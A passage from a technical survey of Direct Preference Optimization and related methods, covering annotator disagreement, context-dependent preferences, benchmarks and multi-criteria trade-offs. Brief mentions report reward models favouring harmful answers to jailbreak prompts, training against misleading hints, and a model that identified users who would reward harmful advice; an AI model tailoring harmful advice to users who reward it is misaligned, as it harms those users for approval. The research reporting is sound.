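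Chidambaram and colleagues rely on a theorem from economics for the general case. It guarantees that unlimited choices among three answers reveal the whole distribution of preferences if each person's score for an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's known features, the features vary enough, and people's preferences are unrelated to which prompts and answers they see. The last condition can easily fail when people write their own prompts, since clinicians and patients ask different questions. Many choices between two answers by the same person can also reveal that person's preferences, but the number needed grows with the number of features.

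Chidambaram and colleagues use such data in EM-DPO, which trains several copies of the policy, one for each hidden type of annotator. It alternates between two steps:

1. Estimate how likely each annotator is to belong to each type, based on how well each copy predicts that annotator's choices.
2. Train each copy with DPO, giving an annotator's choices more weight in the copies whose type they probably belong to.

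Suppose two types of annotator are equally common, and the first type's copy of the model predicts a technical choice with probability 88%, while the second type's copy predicts one with probability 12%. An annotator who makes one technical choice belongs to the first type with probability 88%, and one who makes four belongs to it with probability 99.97%. EM-DPO therefore works much better with several labels from each person. *Mix- and MoE-DPO* (2025) develops a related mixture in which the weight of each component can depend on the prompt.

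The experimental gains are modest. One test used three invented personalities, two of them exact opposites, and each simulated user made one choice. The table shows how often the best copy for each personality correctly predicted that personality's choices.

| Method | Personality 1 | Personality 2 (opposite of 1) | Personality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| EM-DPO, two-way choices | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
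| EM-DPO, three-way choices | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| DPO with known personalities | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Three-way choices helped with the two opposed personalities, but knowing each user's type helped far more. In another test, simulated respondents from four countries each made 32 two-way choices. EM-DPO was more accurate than ordinary DPO for two countries and less accurate for the other two, though its implicit reward gaps were larger for all four. A developer who can ask annotators whether they are clinicians has little reason to infer it.

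### Error or lasting difference

The work discussed so far treats disagreement as a real difference between people, while other work treats it as error around a true answer. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) object that DPO treats a 3-to-2 vote the same as a 5-to-0 vote once the majority has determined the label. Their method estimates the true preference for each pair and how reliable each annotator is. It then gives less weight to pairs on which reliable annotators disagree, although the weight never falls below one half. *RE-PO* (2025) also estimates each annotator's reliability and uses it to calculate how likely each label is to be correct.

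Giving less weight to unusual labels helps when they are errors but loses information when they record a minority's taste, as with the hard examples that KTO ignores. If most annotators are clinicians, a patient who keeps choosing the plain answer gets a lower reliability estimate. Because Huang and colleagues' model also learns each annotator's typical errors, it may count the patient's votes for plain answers as evidence that the technical ones are better. Huang and colleagues say that the "true preference" in their model is a statistical summary and need not be the only correct answer, but the weights still favour people who agree with the consensus.

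The right way to treat disagreement depends on why people disagree. *Diverging Preferences*, an analysis of preference datasets by Zhang and colleagues, found that disagreement often comes from vague prompts, differences in style, or refusals to answer, rather than annotation error (cited in Saravanan, Salla and Kota, *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, 2026). According to Shirali and colleagues, Zhang's team also showed that Bradley-Terry reward models fail to distinguish unanimous agreement from a majority view. These findings weigh against treating all disagreement as error, but they do not justify keeping all of it.

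Saravanan and colleagues ask when preference data can show why people's choices are split. A 50/50 split between two answers could mean that everyone chooses at random, that half always prefer one answer and half the other, or that everyone would have declared a tie if allowed to. Anonymous forced choices look the same in all three cases.

Asking annotators the same question twice separates lasting disagreement from random choice. Suppose half the annotators are clinicians and half are patients, the groups prefer opposite styles, and each person chooses their preferred style 88% of the time. Two annotators picked at random would then disagree 50% of the time, while one annotator asked twice would change their answer only 21% of the time. If everyone chose at random, both figures would be 50%. A "neither" option reveals ties that a forced choice would hide, so a dataset needs both this option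 and repeated questions to distinguish lasting disagreement, random choice and ties.

Saravanan and colleagues tested this only on simulated data. On top of 512 ordinary labels per question, at most 64 repeated pairs and 64 labels with a "neither" option were enough to choose reliably between correcting for noise, personalising and asking for more information. But for 100 questions with the same separation between cases, their mathematical guarantee requires about 18,000 repeated pairs per question to be 95% sure of getting every one right. Estimating lasting disagreement for broad types of question would be more practical. The method also assumes that an annotator's second choice is independent of the first, but real annotators may remember it. And if an annotator imagines a clinician one day and a patient the next, the change looks like random error even though each choice was sensible.

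### Detecting hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tried to detect hidden context without collecting new labels. Their method, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one. They tested it on Anthropic's dialogue data, in which annotators judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The text explained 53% of the variation in scores when a reward model was trained on both kinds of pairs without marking which was which, compared with 89% for a model trained only on helpfulness and 77% for one trained only on harmlessness.

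Using the spread of scores also made a reward model less likely to favour harmful answers to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into giving such answers. The researchers collected these prompts and checked how often a reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of data preferred the harmful answer for 25% of prompts. A model that judged each answer by the low end of its range of scores did so for 13%, while its accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

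Because these comparisons were anonymous, Saravanan and colleagues' result limits what developers can conclude from the spread. The model infers the spread from assumptions about how scores vary, and careless labelling could also widen it. The spread can show developers where to look for hidden context, but they would need other evidence to find its cause.

### Whose preferences should win

Shirali and colleagues argue that average reward is the natural target for a single policy that serves everyone. They prove that, among rules that combine people's scores separately for each answer, only a weighted sum ranks the answers the same way whatever arbitrary constant is added to each person's scores. Weighting everyone equally gives the average.

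This rules out max-min, which maximises the reward of the worst-off group. Suppose clinicians score the technical and plain answers 2 and 0, and patients score them 0 and 2. Ignoring the KL penalty, max-min gives each answer half the time, so both groups get an average of 1. Now add 5 to both patient scores. Patients would make the same choices as before, but clinicians now have the lower score whichever answer is given, so max-min gives the technical answer every time.

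Chidambaram and colleagues instead use a rule that minimises the largest regret of any group. A group's regret is the reward it loses compared with the policy that suits it best. The constants cancel in this difference, so the objection to max-min does not apply. In the blood-test example, the resulting policy gives each answer half the time, even if 70% of people are clinicians, whereas maximising average reward favours the technical answer. In the four-country experiment, a single policy trained with an approximate version of the rule had a largest regret of 1.73, compared with 3.18 for ordinary DPO.

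Average reward has its own problem with scale, because Bradley-Terry scores measure how consistently people choose, not how much they care. The average therefore gives more weight to people who choose consistently, even though they may not have the most at stake, and someone whose choices never varied would outweigh everyone else.

Borda count limits this influence, which can be an advantage. As Siththaranjan and colleagues point out, catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. But Borda count can also reward annotators for misreporting their preferences. Suppose 60% rank the technical answer first, the mixed one second and the plain one last, while 40% rank the mixed answer first and the technical one second. If everyone answers truthfully, the technical answer has an average win rate of 70% and the mixed one 63%. If the 40% pretend to like the technical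 answer least, its win rate drops to 57% and the mixed answer comes first. Annotators could also manipulate average reward by pretending to be certain.

Shirali and colleagues acknowledge that choosing between such rules is a social and political question, and that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight. Anyone who uses DPO accepts a default choice, which also depends on which answers happened to be in the dataset. The choice matters less if the model has information about who is asking and can answer each group differently.

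### Which of these problems RLHF shares

Replacing DPO with standard RLHF would not help the outvoted minority, because RLHF trains its reward model with the same Bradley-Terry loss. It therefore also ranks answers by Borda count, and the ranking depends on which pairs the developers sampled. RLHF also cannot recover the average reward from anonymous labels.

RLHF offers more ways than DPO to use extra information, because its reward model is a separate component. Developers can train a reward model for each group, or one that predicts a range of scores, and combine the results before training the policy. RLHF also avoids the reversals that Gopalan and colleagues describe, as long as the reward model is accurate.

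Shirali and colleagues' experiment with text length suggests that DPO may also have difficulties unrelated to disagreement. A reward model trained on anonymous labels agreed with the average reward in 89.6% of test cases, compared with 67.4% for the DPO policy. Both learned from the same kind of labels with the same loss, so hidden context cannot explain most of the difference.

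## Preferences that depend on the situation

DPO can represent preferences that depend on the situation if the prompt describes that situation. The description can be any text, such as a system message, a user profile, the date or the conversation so far. With s for this description, DPO compares π(y_w | x, s) with π(y_l | x, s). The normalising sum becomes Z(x, s), which still cancels because both answers follow the same text. Rafailov and colleagues' theorem also carries over, with x and s together as the prompt. DPO can therefore express a reward that ranks a technical answer first for clinicians and a plain one first for patients.

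DPO can represent situational preferences if its input describes the situation, but this does not guarantee that a model will learn them. The annotator has to see the description, the training record has to include it, and the dataset has to make it useful for predicting which response is preferred.

### How the situation gets lost

Annotators often don't know who asked the question. If an annotator chose the plain answer with a patient in mind, and a developer later adds the correct description "The user is a haematologist" to the prompt, the example now marks the wrong answer as preferred. Training on it teaches the model to give haematologists the plain answer.

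In other cases the rater knows the situation but the prompt omits it. Users who rate an answer know whether they are clinicians, but this information is lost if the data includes only the question, the answers and the rating. DPO then averages over situations as it averages over people.

A model may fail to learn that preferences depend on the situation, even when the prompt describes the situation completely. Suppose every blood-test record describes a patient, and the plain answer is always preferred. A model can fit these records perfectly by learning that plain answers are better for everyone. *mDPO* (2024) describes a similar failure in models that take images as well as text. After standard DPO training, a model may ignore the image and make an educated guess, although the labels depended on the image. *Context Blindness in DPO* (2026) also deals with using DPO to stop such models from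 describing things that the image does not show.

The remedy is to include the same question in two situations with opposite winners. For the blood test, the two records would be:

| Field | First record | Second record |
|---|---|---|
| system message | The user is a haematologist. | The user is a patient with no medical training. |
| question | What does my blood test result mean? Ferritin 9 µg/L, haemoglobin normal. | The same |
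| chosen | Depleted iron stores without anaemia. Investigate for blood loss or malabsorption. | Your iron stores are low, but you are not anaemic. Ask your doctor what might be causing this and whether you should take iron. |
| rejected | The plain answer | The technical answer |

Suppose the policy ignores the system message and has an implicit reward gap of g in favour of the technical answer. This gap is right for one record and wrong for the other, so the average loss is

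½ · (−log σ(g) − log σ(−g))

The loss is lowest at g = 0, where it is 0.69, the same as before training. At g = 2, it is 1.13. A policy that uses the system message can have a gap of 2 in the right direction on both records, which lowers the loss to 0.13. With only one of the records, a policy could reach 0.13 without using the message.

The two records also rule out length and the mention of a doctor as explanations for the labels, because the plain answer is longer and mentions a doctor, but wins once and loses once.

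### Separating the situation from the judgment

Annotators agree only about 65% of the time on which of two answers is better. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) attribute part of this disagreement to missing context. They give the example of a medical question whose best answer depends on whether the user is a doctor. They propose first identifying the context, then comparing the answers within it.

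The error splits in the same way. Let Δ_z be the true score gap between two answers in context z, and let p(z) be the chance of that context given the prompt. With hats for a model's estimates, the error in the average gap is at most

Σ p(z) · |Δ_z − Δ̂_z| + Σ |Δ̂_z| · |p(z) − p̂(z)|

The first sum measures errors in judging the answers, and the second measures errors in the probabilities assigned to contexts. Suppose 30% of the people asking are clinicians with a gap of 2 and the rest are patients with a gap of −2, so the true average is −0.8. A model that has the correct gap for each group but assigns the groups equal probability estimates 0, and its whole error of 0.8 comes from the second sum.

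The error can be larger for a single user. A model that treats a clinician as a patient uses a gap of −2 instead of 2, an error of 4. If the clinician and the patient would prefer the same answer by the same amount, the wrong guess causes no error. Developers therefore mainly need to record the facts that change which answer is better, or by how much.

Pitis and colleagues tested whether models use context by having GPT-4 Turbo generate more than 20,000 records in matched pairs, where changing the context reverses the preference. In one example, a student wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The better answer covers vitamins and history if the essay is for a nutrition class, and sales if it is for a business competition. The context is either a stated criterion or a description of the user's scenario. In a check of 100 samples of each kind, people agreed with the labels 97% and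 95% of the time.

The researchers then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral reward model on these records and ordinary preference data. The table shows how often each model chose the right answer when given the context. Multifaceted Bench is a separate dataset whose system prompts supply the context.

| Model | Stated criteria | Scenarios | Multifaceted Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral reward model | 86.7% | 74.9% | 67.9% |
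| The same after fine-tuning | 98.5% | 96.2% | 78.7% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 92.5% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% | 64.0% |

Without the context, all four scored close to 50%. The fine-tuned model had an advantage in the first two columns because it trained on the same kind of data, so its 11-point gain on Multifaceted Bench is more informative.

Some models also ignored context that should have determined which answer they rated higher. The researchers added an instruction to rate bad answers higher, so a model that fully followed it would have agreed with the original labels on close to zero pairs. On one dataset, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct model still agreed with them on 86.5% of pairs, and the fine-tuned model agreed on 29.3%.

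Identifying the context was harder than using it. When GPT-4 guessed the context for Chatbot Arena votes from the prompt and the two answers, the fine-tuned model's accuracy rose only from 77.2% to 78.1%. When GPT-4 also saw which answer had won, accuracy rose to 90.9%. A context guessed this way partly reveals the winner, so the higher figure is what the model could achieve with an unusually well-informed guess.

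A user's past choices are another source of context. Pitis and colleagues invented five user profiles, had GPT-4 Turbo label data according to each, and had GPT-4 infer the profile from past choices. Average accuracy was 53% with no profile, 64% with a profile inferred from 2 choices, 76% with one inferred from 32, and 80% with the true profile. Real people are probably less consistent than GPT-4 Turbo. Pitis and colleagues also trained a reward model, and DPO policies may learn less from the same data, as they did in Shirali and colleagues' test with text length.

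### Setting the preference in the system message

Some developers build reversals directly into DPO's training data. *Configurable Safety Tuning of Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data* (2024) starts with an original answer y₀ and a safer revision y₁. One system prompt, s₁, asks for safe answers, and another, s₀, asks for uncensored ones. The method assumes that

P(y₁ preferred to y₀ | x, s₁) = 1 − P(y₁ preferred to y₀ | x, s₀)

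so each existing pair provides a second record with the opposite label. The loss stays the same, and nobody has to collect more preferences.

*Configurable Preference Tuning with Rubric-Guided Synthetic Data* (2025) extends this beyond safety. A model summarises a rubric and a target score into a system prompt of two or three sentences. Each answer is preferred under the prompt for its own target score and rejected under the prompt for the other score. *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization* (2024) argues that earlier work used too few kinds of system message to cover the range of human preferences, and varies the messages much more widely for the same instruction.

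Reversing labels takes little effort, but it is correct only if the situations call for opposite choices. If the plain answer in the blood-test pair also misread the ferritin level, the technical answer should be preferred for patients as well as haematologists, and reversing the pair would train the model to misinform patients. A developer would have to reverse only pairs that differ only in what the situation changes, which here is the style.

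### Keeping the same winner across contexts

Some preference pairs should keep the same winner whatever the context. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (Sun, Chow and colleagues, 2026) studies prompts that contain a hint, such as a forum reply or a note from an answer key. A model should reject wrong hints, but one that learns to distrust every hint will also reject correct ones.

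The SCOPE method collects questions that a model answers correctly on its own but gets wrong after a misleading hint. It pairs the correct answer with the wrong one and places the same pair in four contexts: no hint, a misleading hint, a correct hint and irrelevant text. The correct answer is the preferred response in all four. Each context supplies a quarter of the training data, and the loss is the standard DPO loss.

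The researchers tested on 1,000 other questions in the same four versions. They adapted 800 from existing benchmarks, and annotators wrote the other 200. The table shows accuracy for Llama-3.2-3B. The last column covers the questions the model answered correctly without a hint and gives the share it got wrong with a misleading one.

| Training | No hint | Misleading hint | Correct hint | Irrelevant text | Turned wrong |
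|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | 54.4% | 78.5% | 69.3% | 31.5% |
| SFT on all four contexts | 67.5% | 61.7% | 73.5% | 68.7% | 20.4% |
| DPO on misleading hints only | 70.9% | 63.3% | 56.4% | 70.6% | 23.3% |
| SCOPE | 72.0% | 63.1% | 80.0% | 71.6% | 20.6% |

Training with DPO only on misleading hints lowered the model's accuracy by 22 points when the hint was correct. SCOPE resisted misleading hints about as well as DPO did, without that loss. On Qwen3-4B, the same DPO training lowered accuracy with correct hints only from 98.1% to 95.4%, while SCOPE left it unchanged. The 22-point drop is too large to dismiss, but small differences between methods may not be reliable because Sun and colleagues trained with a single random seed.

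A blood-test dataset needs both SCOPE's pairs, which teach a model what should stay the same across contexts, and reversed pairs, which teach it what should change with the context. An answer that misreads the ferritin level should lose to an accurate one in every situation, but the preference between two accurate answers should depend on the reader.

### Comparing answers to different prompts

DPO normally compares two answers to the same prompt. Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, instead ask which of two answers better serves its own prompt. Their method, Joint Preference Optimization (JPO), replaces the probability of an answer given its prompt with the joint probability of prompt and answer:

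L_JPO = −(average of log σ( β · log(π_θ(x_w, y_w) / π_ref(x_w, y_w)) − β · log(π_θ(x_l, y_l) / π_ref(x_l, y_l)) ))

If the prompts are the same, this is the DPO loss. If they differ, the DPO derivation leaves the terms Z(x_w) and Z(x_l), which do not cancel. Treating the prompt and answer as one text avoids this, because a single constant then normalises all texts. But the loss then also contains the probability of each prompt, so training can lower the loss by making the winning prompt more likely, without improving the answer.

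Comparing answers to different prompts revealed preferences that ordinary pairs miss. When Bansal and colleagues paired answers that had both won, or both lost, against an alternative for their own prompt, annotators clearly preferred one in 71% of cases. When one answer had won its original comparison and the other had lost, annotators preferred the earlier loser in 19% of the new comparisons, and 28% were ties. One reason is that a "chosen" answer was only judged better than the alternative shown with it.

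With Mistral-7B, JPO's win rate was 5.2 points higher than DPO's on summarisation and 3.3 points higher on dialogue. JPO had twice as many comparisons in those tests, but with equal numbers it still led by 4.2 points on summarisation. ChatGPT both supplied the training labels and judged the results, so part of the gain may reflect a closer match to ChatGPT's judgments.

Bansal and colleagues paired prompts at random, so they did not test situational preferences directly. Researchers could use the same loss to compare a plain answer given to a patient with the same answer given to a haematologist, which would isolate how well one answer fits two readers. The choice of comparisons would matter, because 1,000 prompt-answer pairs allow almost 500,000 of them and many make little sense. Bansal and colleagues give the example of comparing a reply about cooking fried rice with one about stealing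 a neighbour's wifi.

### Inferring what the user wants

When the prompt does not describe the situation, a model can try to infer it. Wang, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *A-IPO*, add a module that does this before the policy answers. (A-IPO stands for Adaptive Intent-driven Preference Optimization and is unrelated to IPO.) A language model breaks the prompt into smaller questions, the system retrieves relevant text from Wikipedia and removes statements that fail a fact check, and a classifier then predicts the user's intent, I. The policy conditions on I as well as on the prompt, and the reward gains a bonus for answers that match it:

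r′(x, y, I) = r(x, y, I) + λ · sim(y, I)

Wang and colleagues prove that the bonus raises the predicted probability of the recorded choice whenever the preferred answer matches the intent better. Adding any positive number to the score gap would do the same, so the proof is weak evidence that the policy improves. In their loss, the bonus is separate from the DPO term and depends only on the inferred intent and two fixed answers, so it can train the intent module but gives the policy no gradient.

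The experiments are more informative. On Real-pref, a dataset of cultural and community preferences that Wang and colleagues built, the win rates were:

| Method | GPT2-Large | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained base model | 43.3% | 29.7% |
| DPO | 58.6% | 31.9% |
| A-IPO with one average intent for every prompt | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| A-IPO | 68.1% | 41.6% |

The 24.8-point gain in the abstract is over the base model, and the gain over DPO is about 10 points on each model. The gain over DPO disappeared on GPT2-Large when the researchers replaced the inferred intents with an average one. Most of it remained on Pythia, so something other than inference must have helped there. A-IPO also learned from intent labels that DPO did not have, and GPT2-Large and Pythia were both small and already old in 2025.

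In one of the paper's examples, the prompt is a question about which drink most likely caused Ali Khalid's fatty liver disease, and A-IPO is supposed to infer a cultural background that DPO would miss. But a name is poor evidence of what someone drinks, and a medical answer that relied on it could overlook the real cause. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in their ethics statement that wrong or biased inferences may amplify stereotypes.

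### When a known preference should not apply

*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests whether current models, given both a user's preference and the situation, can identify when the preference should affect the answer. Its benchmark has 1,227 pairs of situations based on 45 preferences. In each pair, the stored preference and the request stay the same, but the preference should guide the answer in only one situation. The situations differ, for example, in who the recommendation is for, how much time there is or what the user can afford.

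Each model receives the preference in a list with 15 other memories, followed by the situation and the request. In the selection test, it chooses among four replies. One follows the preference, one departs from it and acknowledges this, one departs from it without comment, and one answers an unrelated task. In the free-writing test, the model writes its own reply. It succeeds on a pair only if it handles both situations correctly.

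| Model | Selection: success | Free writing: preference used in both situations | Free writing: success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4% | 88.7% | 9.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 59.5% | 83.6% | 10.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.4% | 90.8% | 5.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 71.0% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9% | 75.1% | 18.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.2% | 81.3% | 13.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 54.1% | 81.2% | 12.7% |
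| Grok 4.6 | 23.6% | 92.0% | 3.6% |

Most models often selected the right reply, but they rarely wrote one for both situations. In one example, the user drinks only hand-poured single-origin coffee and is at a market with just enough credit for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 selected the reply that recommended the urn, but when it wrote its own reply, it told the user to skip the urn and get coffee at another shop later.

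Some coffee drinkers would welcome that advice, so the benchmark relies on judgments about when a preference applies. Two annotators agreed on 99% of these decisions, although they checked 200 pairs from a revised version of the data. An AI judge scored the free-writing responses and counted even implicit reliance on a preference as use. Lu and colleagues excluded pairs in which a model hedged by offering one option for each case. These choices affect the exact percentages, but scoring alone is unlikely to explain why every model had a success rate below 20%.

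A stricter instruction, which distinguished whether a preference is true from whether it applies, helped somewhat, raising GPT-6 Astra's success in free writing from 17.9% to 26.8%. Filtering memories by relevance did not address the problem, because the filter accepted the preference in both situations for 98.6% of pairs. For example, a love of good coffee is relevant to any question about coffee, whether or not the user can afford it.

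PairPref shows that putting the right facts in the prompt is not enough, although it does not test DPO and these models went through many kinds of training. The benchmark's format would suit DPO training, since each pair of situations already contains replies that should be preferred in one and rejected in the other.

### Preferences that change after collection

Time is part of the situation too. If new medical guidelines change when doctors treat low ferritin, older preference pairs may favour advice that annotators would now reject. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, let the reward depend on time, r(x, y, t), and give older pairs less weight. Their method, non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO), multiplies the DPO loss on a pair from time t by

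γ^(T − t − 1)

where T is the present and γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, the newest pairs have a weight of 1 and pairs from 14 steps earlier have a weight of about 0.49. Suppose data arrive evenly over 100 steps and preferences change for the last 20. The new preferences then make up 20% of the pairs but about 65% of the total weight.

Son and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7b-chat with simulated changes. In one experiment, survey preferences shifted gradually from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO predicted the final preferences with an accuracy above 60%, compared with about 55% for DPO. In a second experiment, the labels switched abruptly from one reward model's choices to another's. When the switch came late and affected most pairs, NS-DPO led by as much as 20 points. When nothing changed, the two methods did equally well.

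The researchers also tried writing the time step into the prompt and training with ordinary DPO. This did not meaningfully improve the results, which counts against the simplest version of the defence that any situation can be written into the prompt. However, they tested the model at step 101, which never appeared in training, so it would have had to extrapolate from earlier steps. A step number also gives little information about why preferences changed. Describing the new guideline in the prompt might work better, but the researchers did not test this.

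Discounting old data shrinks the effective dataset. With γ = 0.95, 100 time steps of data carry about as much total weight as 20 undiscounted steps. NS-DPO also discounts pairs by age alone, although a preference for accurate answers does not become outdated. If a developer surveyed clinicians in the first round and patients in the last, NS-DPO would discount the clinicians' preferences as if they were outdated.

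### Preferences over whole conversations

In a conversation, the situation often becomes clear gradually. A user may ask about ferritin and mention working in a haematology ward three turns later. Ordinary DPO can condition on the conversation so far, but it compares replies at a single turn, so it cannot reward a reply for its effect on later turns. A clarifying question such as "Are you asking about yourself or a patient?" may lose to a full answer in that comparison, even though it may lead to a better conversation.

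Comparing whole conversations brings other problems. Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025) point out in *SDPO* that a bad conversation may contain many good turns, which training would discourage. A conversation may also go well because the other speaker behaved differently. Conversations of different lengths also create a mathematical problem. In the paper's derivation, each turn's reward contains the same unknown constant, β · log Z, so if the better conversation has five turns and the worse one three, two of these constants do not cancel.

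Segment-Level Direct Preference Optimization (SDPO) compares parts of conversations with equal numbers of turns, so the constants cancel. For each conversation that goes badly, the method has four steps:

1. GPT-4o finds the turn where the model made a mistake.
2. The model continues the conversation from that point five times, and the best continuation becomes the positive example if it beats the original.
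3. GPT-4o selects the part of that continuation that made the difference.
4. DPO compares this segment with an equally long one from the original, adding up the log-ratios over all turns.

Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to play characters with private social goals, for example in negotiations. GPT-4o scored how well the model achieved its goal from 0 to 10. ETO and DMPO are earlier methods that compare whole conversations.

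| Method | Goal score with a copy of itself | Goal score with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of GPT-4 Turbo | 7.81 | 7.53 |
| DPO on single turns | 7.95 | 7.80 |
| ETO | 8.29 | 8.02 |
| DMPO | 8.28 | 8.00 |
| SDPO | 8.56 | 8.13 |

Comparing more than one turn clearly helped when the model talked to a copy of itself. With GPT-4o as the partner, SDPO's lead over ETO was only 0.11 points, in a single test run. GPT-4o also found the mistakes, chose the segments and scored the results. The experiment supports training on several turns at once but did not test whether a model learns to find out who it is talking to.

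### What recording the situation costs

Ten yes-or-no facts about a user allow 1,024 possible situations, and no dataset will contain every question in all of them. Pitis and colleagues expect contexts to be fewer than possible answers, and suggest that annotators' time may be better used describing the context than ranking more answers without it. In their profile experiments, 32 choices captured most of the benefit of the true profile, which supports this suggestion. However, a profile describes a lasting taste, and PairPref shows that models can be very bad at judging when such a taste applies.

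Useful context is also often private. A job title such as "haematologist" may be harmless in a training record, but an age, a diagnosis and a home town together could identify someone. Developers can reduce the risk by recording only facts that change the preferred answer and using broad categories. How the model later uses stored facts also needs attention. Lu and colleagues list separate benchmarks for inappropriate disclosure and for the use of sensitive history. Knowing the user can also make a model more dangerous, as when Williams and colleagues' model identified the users who would reward harmful advice.

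Wrong guesses about a user's role can leave users worse off on average than no personalisation. Suppose 70% of people who ask about blood tests are patients and 30% are clinicians. A model that always gives the plain answer fails the 30% who are clinicians. A model that guesses the role correctly 80% of the time, for both groups, fails only 20% of people, but 14% of all askers are now patients who get the technical answer. If giving a clinician the plain answer does 1 unit of harm and giving a patient the technical answer does 3, the average harm per person rises from 0.30 with the plain answer to 0.48 with guessing. In that case, the model would do better to ask users their role.

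## Priorities among criteria

A model told that it is writing for a haematologist still needs a rule for whether better style can make up for a medical error. If the rule is a trade-off, a large enough gain in style can outweigh the error. If accuracy has strict priority, no gain in style is enough, and style only breaks ties between equally accurate answers. Mathematicians call this second kind of ordering lexicographic, because dictionaries also compare the second letters of words only when the first letters match.

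### What a single score can represent

DPO ranks answers by a single score. Suppose accuracy and brevity are whole numbers from 0 to 10, and an answer's score is w · accuracy + brevity, where w is the weight on accuracy. An accuracy-first rule is hardest to satisfy when one answer leads by one point in accuracy and trails by ten in brevity. The more accurate answer then scores w − 10 points higher, so any weight above 10 ranks every pair correctly.

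Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two answers' scores determines how often people are predicted to choose each one, so ranking the answers correctly is not enough. With a weight of 11, the gap in the hardest case is 1, and the model predicts that people will choose the less accurate answer in 27% of such comparisons. Someone who strictly prioritises accuracy would never choose it. A weight of 15 lowers the figure to 0.7%, but no finite weight brings it to zero.

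The best policy for these scores breaks the priority much less often. With β = 0.1, a score gap of 1 multiplies the reference model's odds of the more accurate answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The policy can still break the priority if the reference model makes the less accurate answer far more likely, for instance 100,000 times as likely.

On continuous scales, no weight can make accuracy take priority over brevity in every case. With a weight of 1,000 on accuracy, a lead of 0.005 adds only 5 points, and a ten-point lead in brevity outweighs it. A more complicated formula would not help, because each level of accuracy would need its own range of scores, separate from all the others, and the number line cannot fit a separate range for every point on a continuous scale.

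This problem doesn't arise for real answers, because there are only finitely many texts up to a given length. One could in principle list them from worst to best and use each answer's place as its score. A suitable score therefore exists, but training may not find it. Few people would want a strict priority on a fine scale anyway, since a minute gain in accuracy would then justify an answer ten times as long. A threshold such as "never misread the result" is more plausible. It makes accuracy a yes-or-no criterion, and a weight above 10 is again enough to put it first.

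### What pairs reveal about priorities

A comparison shows which criterion comes first only if the criteria favour different answers. Consider a dataset with three pairs:

| Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|
| accuracy 9, brevity 6 | accuracy 5, brevity 3 |
| accuracy 7, brevity 8 | accuracy 7, brevity 4 |
| accuracy 8, brevity 5 | accuracy 6, brevity 5 |

Putting accuracy first, putting brevity first, and any weighted sum of the two with positive weights all predict the same three choices. The two hierarchies make different predictions only when one response is more accurate and the other is briefer, such as accuracy 8 and brevity 2 against accuracy 6 and brevity 9.

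If the annotator chooses the more accurate answer in that pair, brevity cannot come first. But the choice also fits an ordinary trade-off with any accuracy weight above 3.5. Only pairs close to the hardest case, a one-point lead in accuracy against a ten-point lead in brevity, can distinguish a strict priority from a heavy weight. Such pairs are rare. If the two criteria were independent and all values equally likely, 41% of random pairs would contain a conflict, but only about one in 730 would be the hardest case. Datasets that pair a strong model's answers with a weak model's, as Olmo 3's does, probably contain even fewer conflicts, because the strong model's answer is often better in most respects. Developers who want to teach a priority will usually have to create the conflicts on purpose.

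### Weighting and mixing criteria

If annotators judge each criterion separately, developers can decide later how much each should count. Multi-objective DPO (MODPO) builds the weights into the loss. Suppose the policy should maximise w₁r₁ + w₂r₂, and a set of pairs records preferences on criterion 1 alone. Solving DPO's formula for r₁ gives

P(y_w preferred to y_l on criterion 1 | x) = σ( (1/w₁) · [ r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l) − w₂ · (r₂(x, y_w) − r₂(x, y_l)) ] )

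The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, and a separately trained reward model supplies r₂. The result resembles ODPO, except that the offset comes from the other criterion instead of the strength of the preference.

Suppose the plain blood-test answer leads by 1 in style but trails by 2 in accuracy. With both weights at 0.5, the target gap is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5, so the policy learns to favour the technical answer even though the plain one is labelled better in style. With the same accuracy gap but a style lead of 3, it would learn to favour the plain answer. The weights therefore determine how the criteria trade off, but don't give either one strict priority.

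Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing*, mix preferences instead of rewards. Their method, λ-DPO, starts with a probability distribution over several answers for each criterion, p₁ to p_m, and averages them with weights λ₁ to λ_m that add up to 1:

p_λ(y_i | x) = λ₁ · p₁(y_i | x) + … + λ_m · p_m(y_i | x)

L = −(average over prompts of the sum over answers of p_λ(y_i | x) · log P_θ(y_i | x))

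Here P_θ(y_i | x) is exp(r̂(x, y_i)) divided by the sum of exp(r̂(x, y_j)) over all answers y_j. A target that is a weighted mixture of the criteria's distributions cannot give one criterion strict priority over another. If brevity has a weight of 0.2 and the shorter answer has 90% of the brevity distribution, that answer's target share is at least 18%, however inaccurate the answer is.

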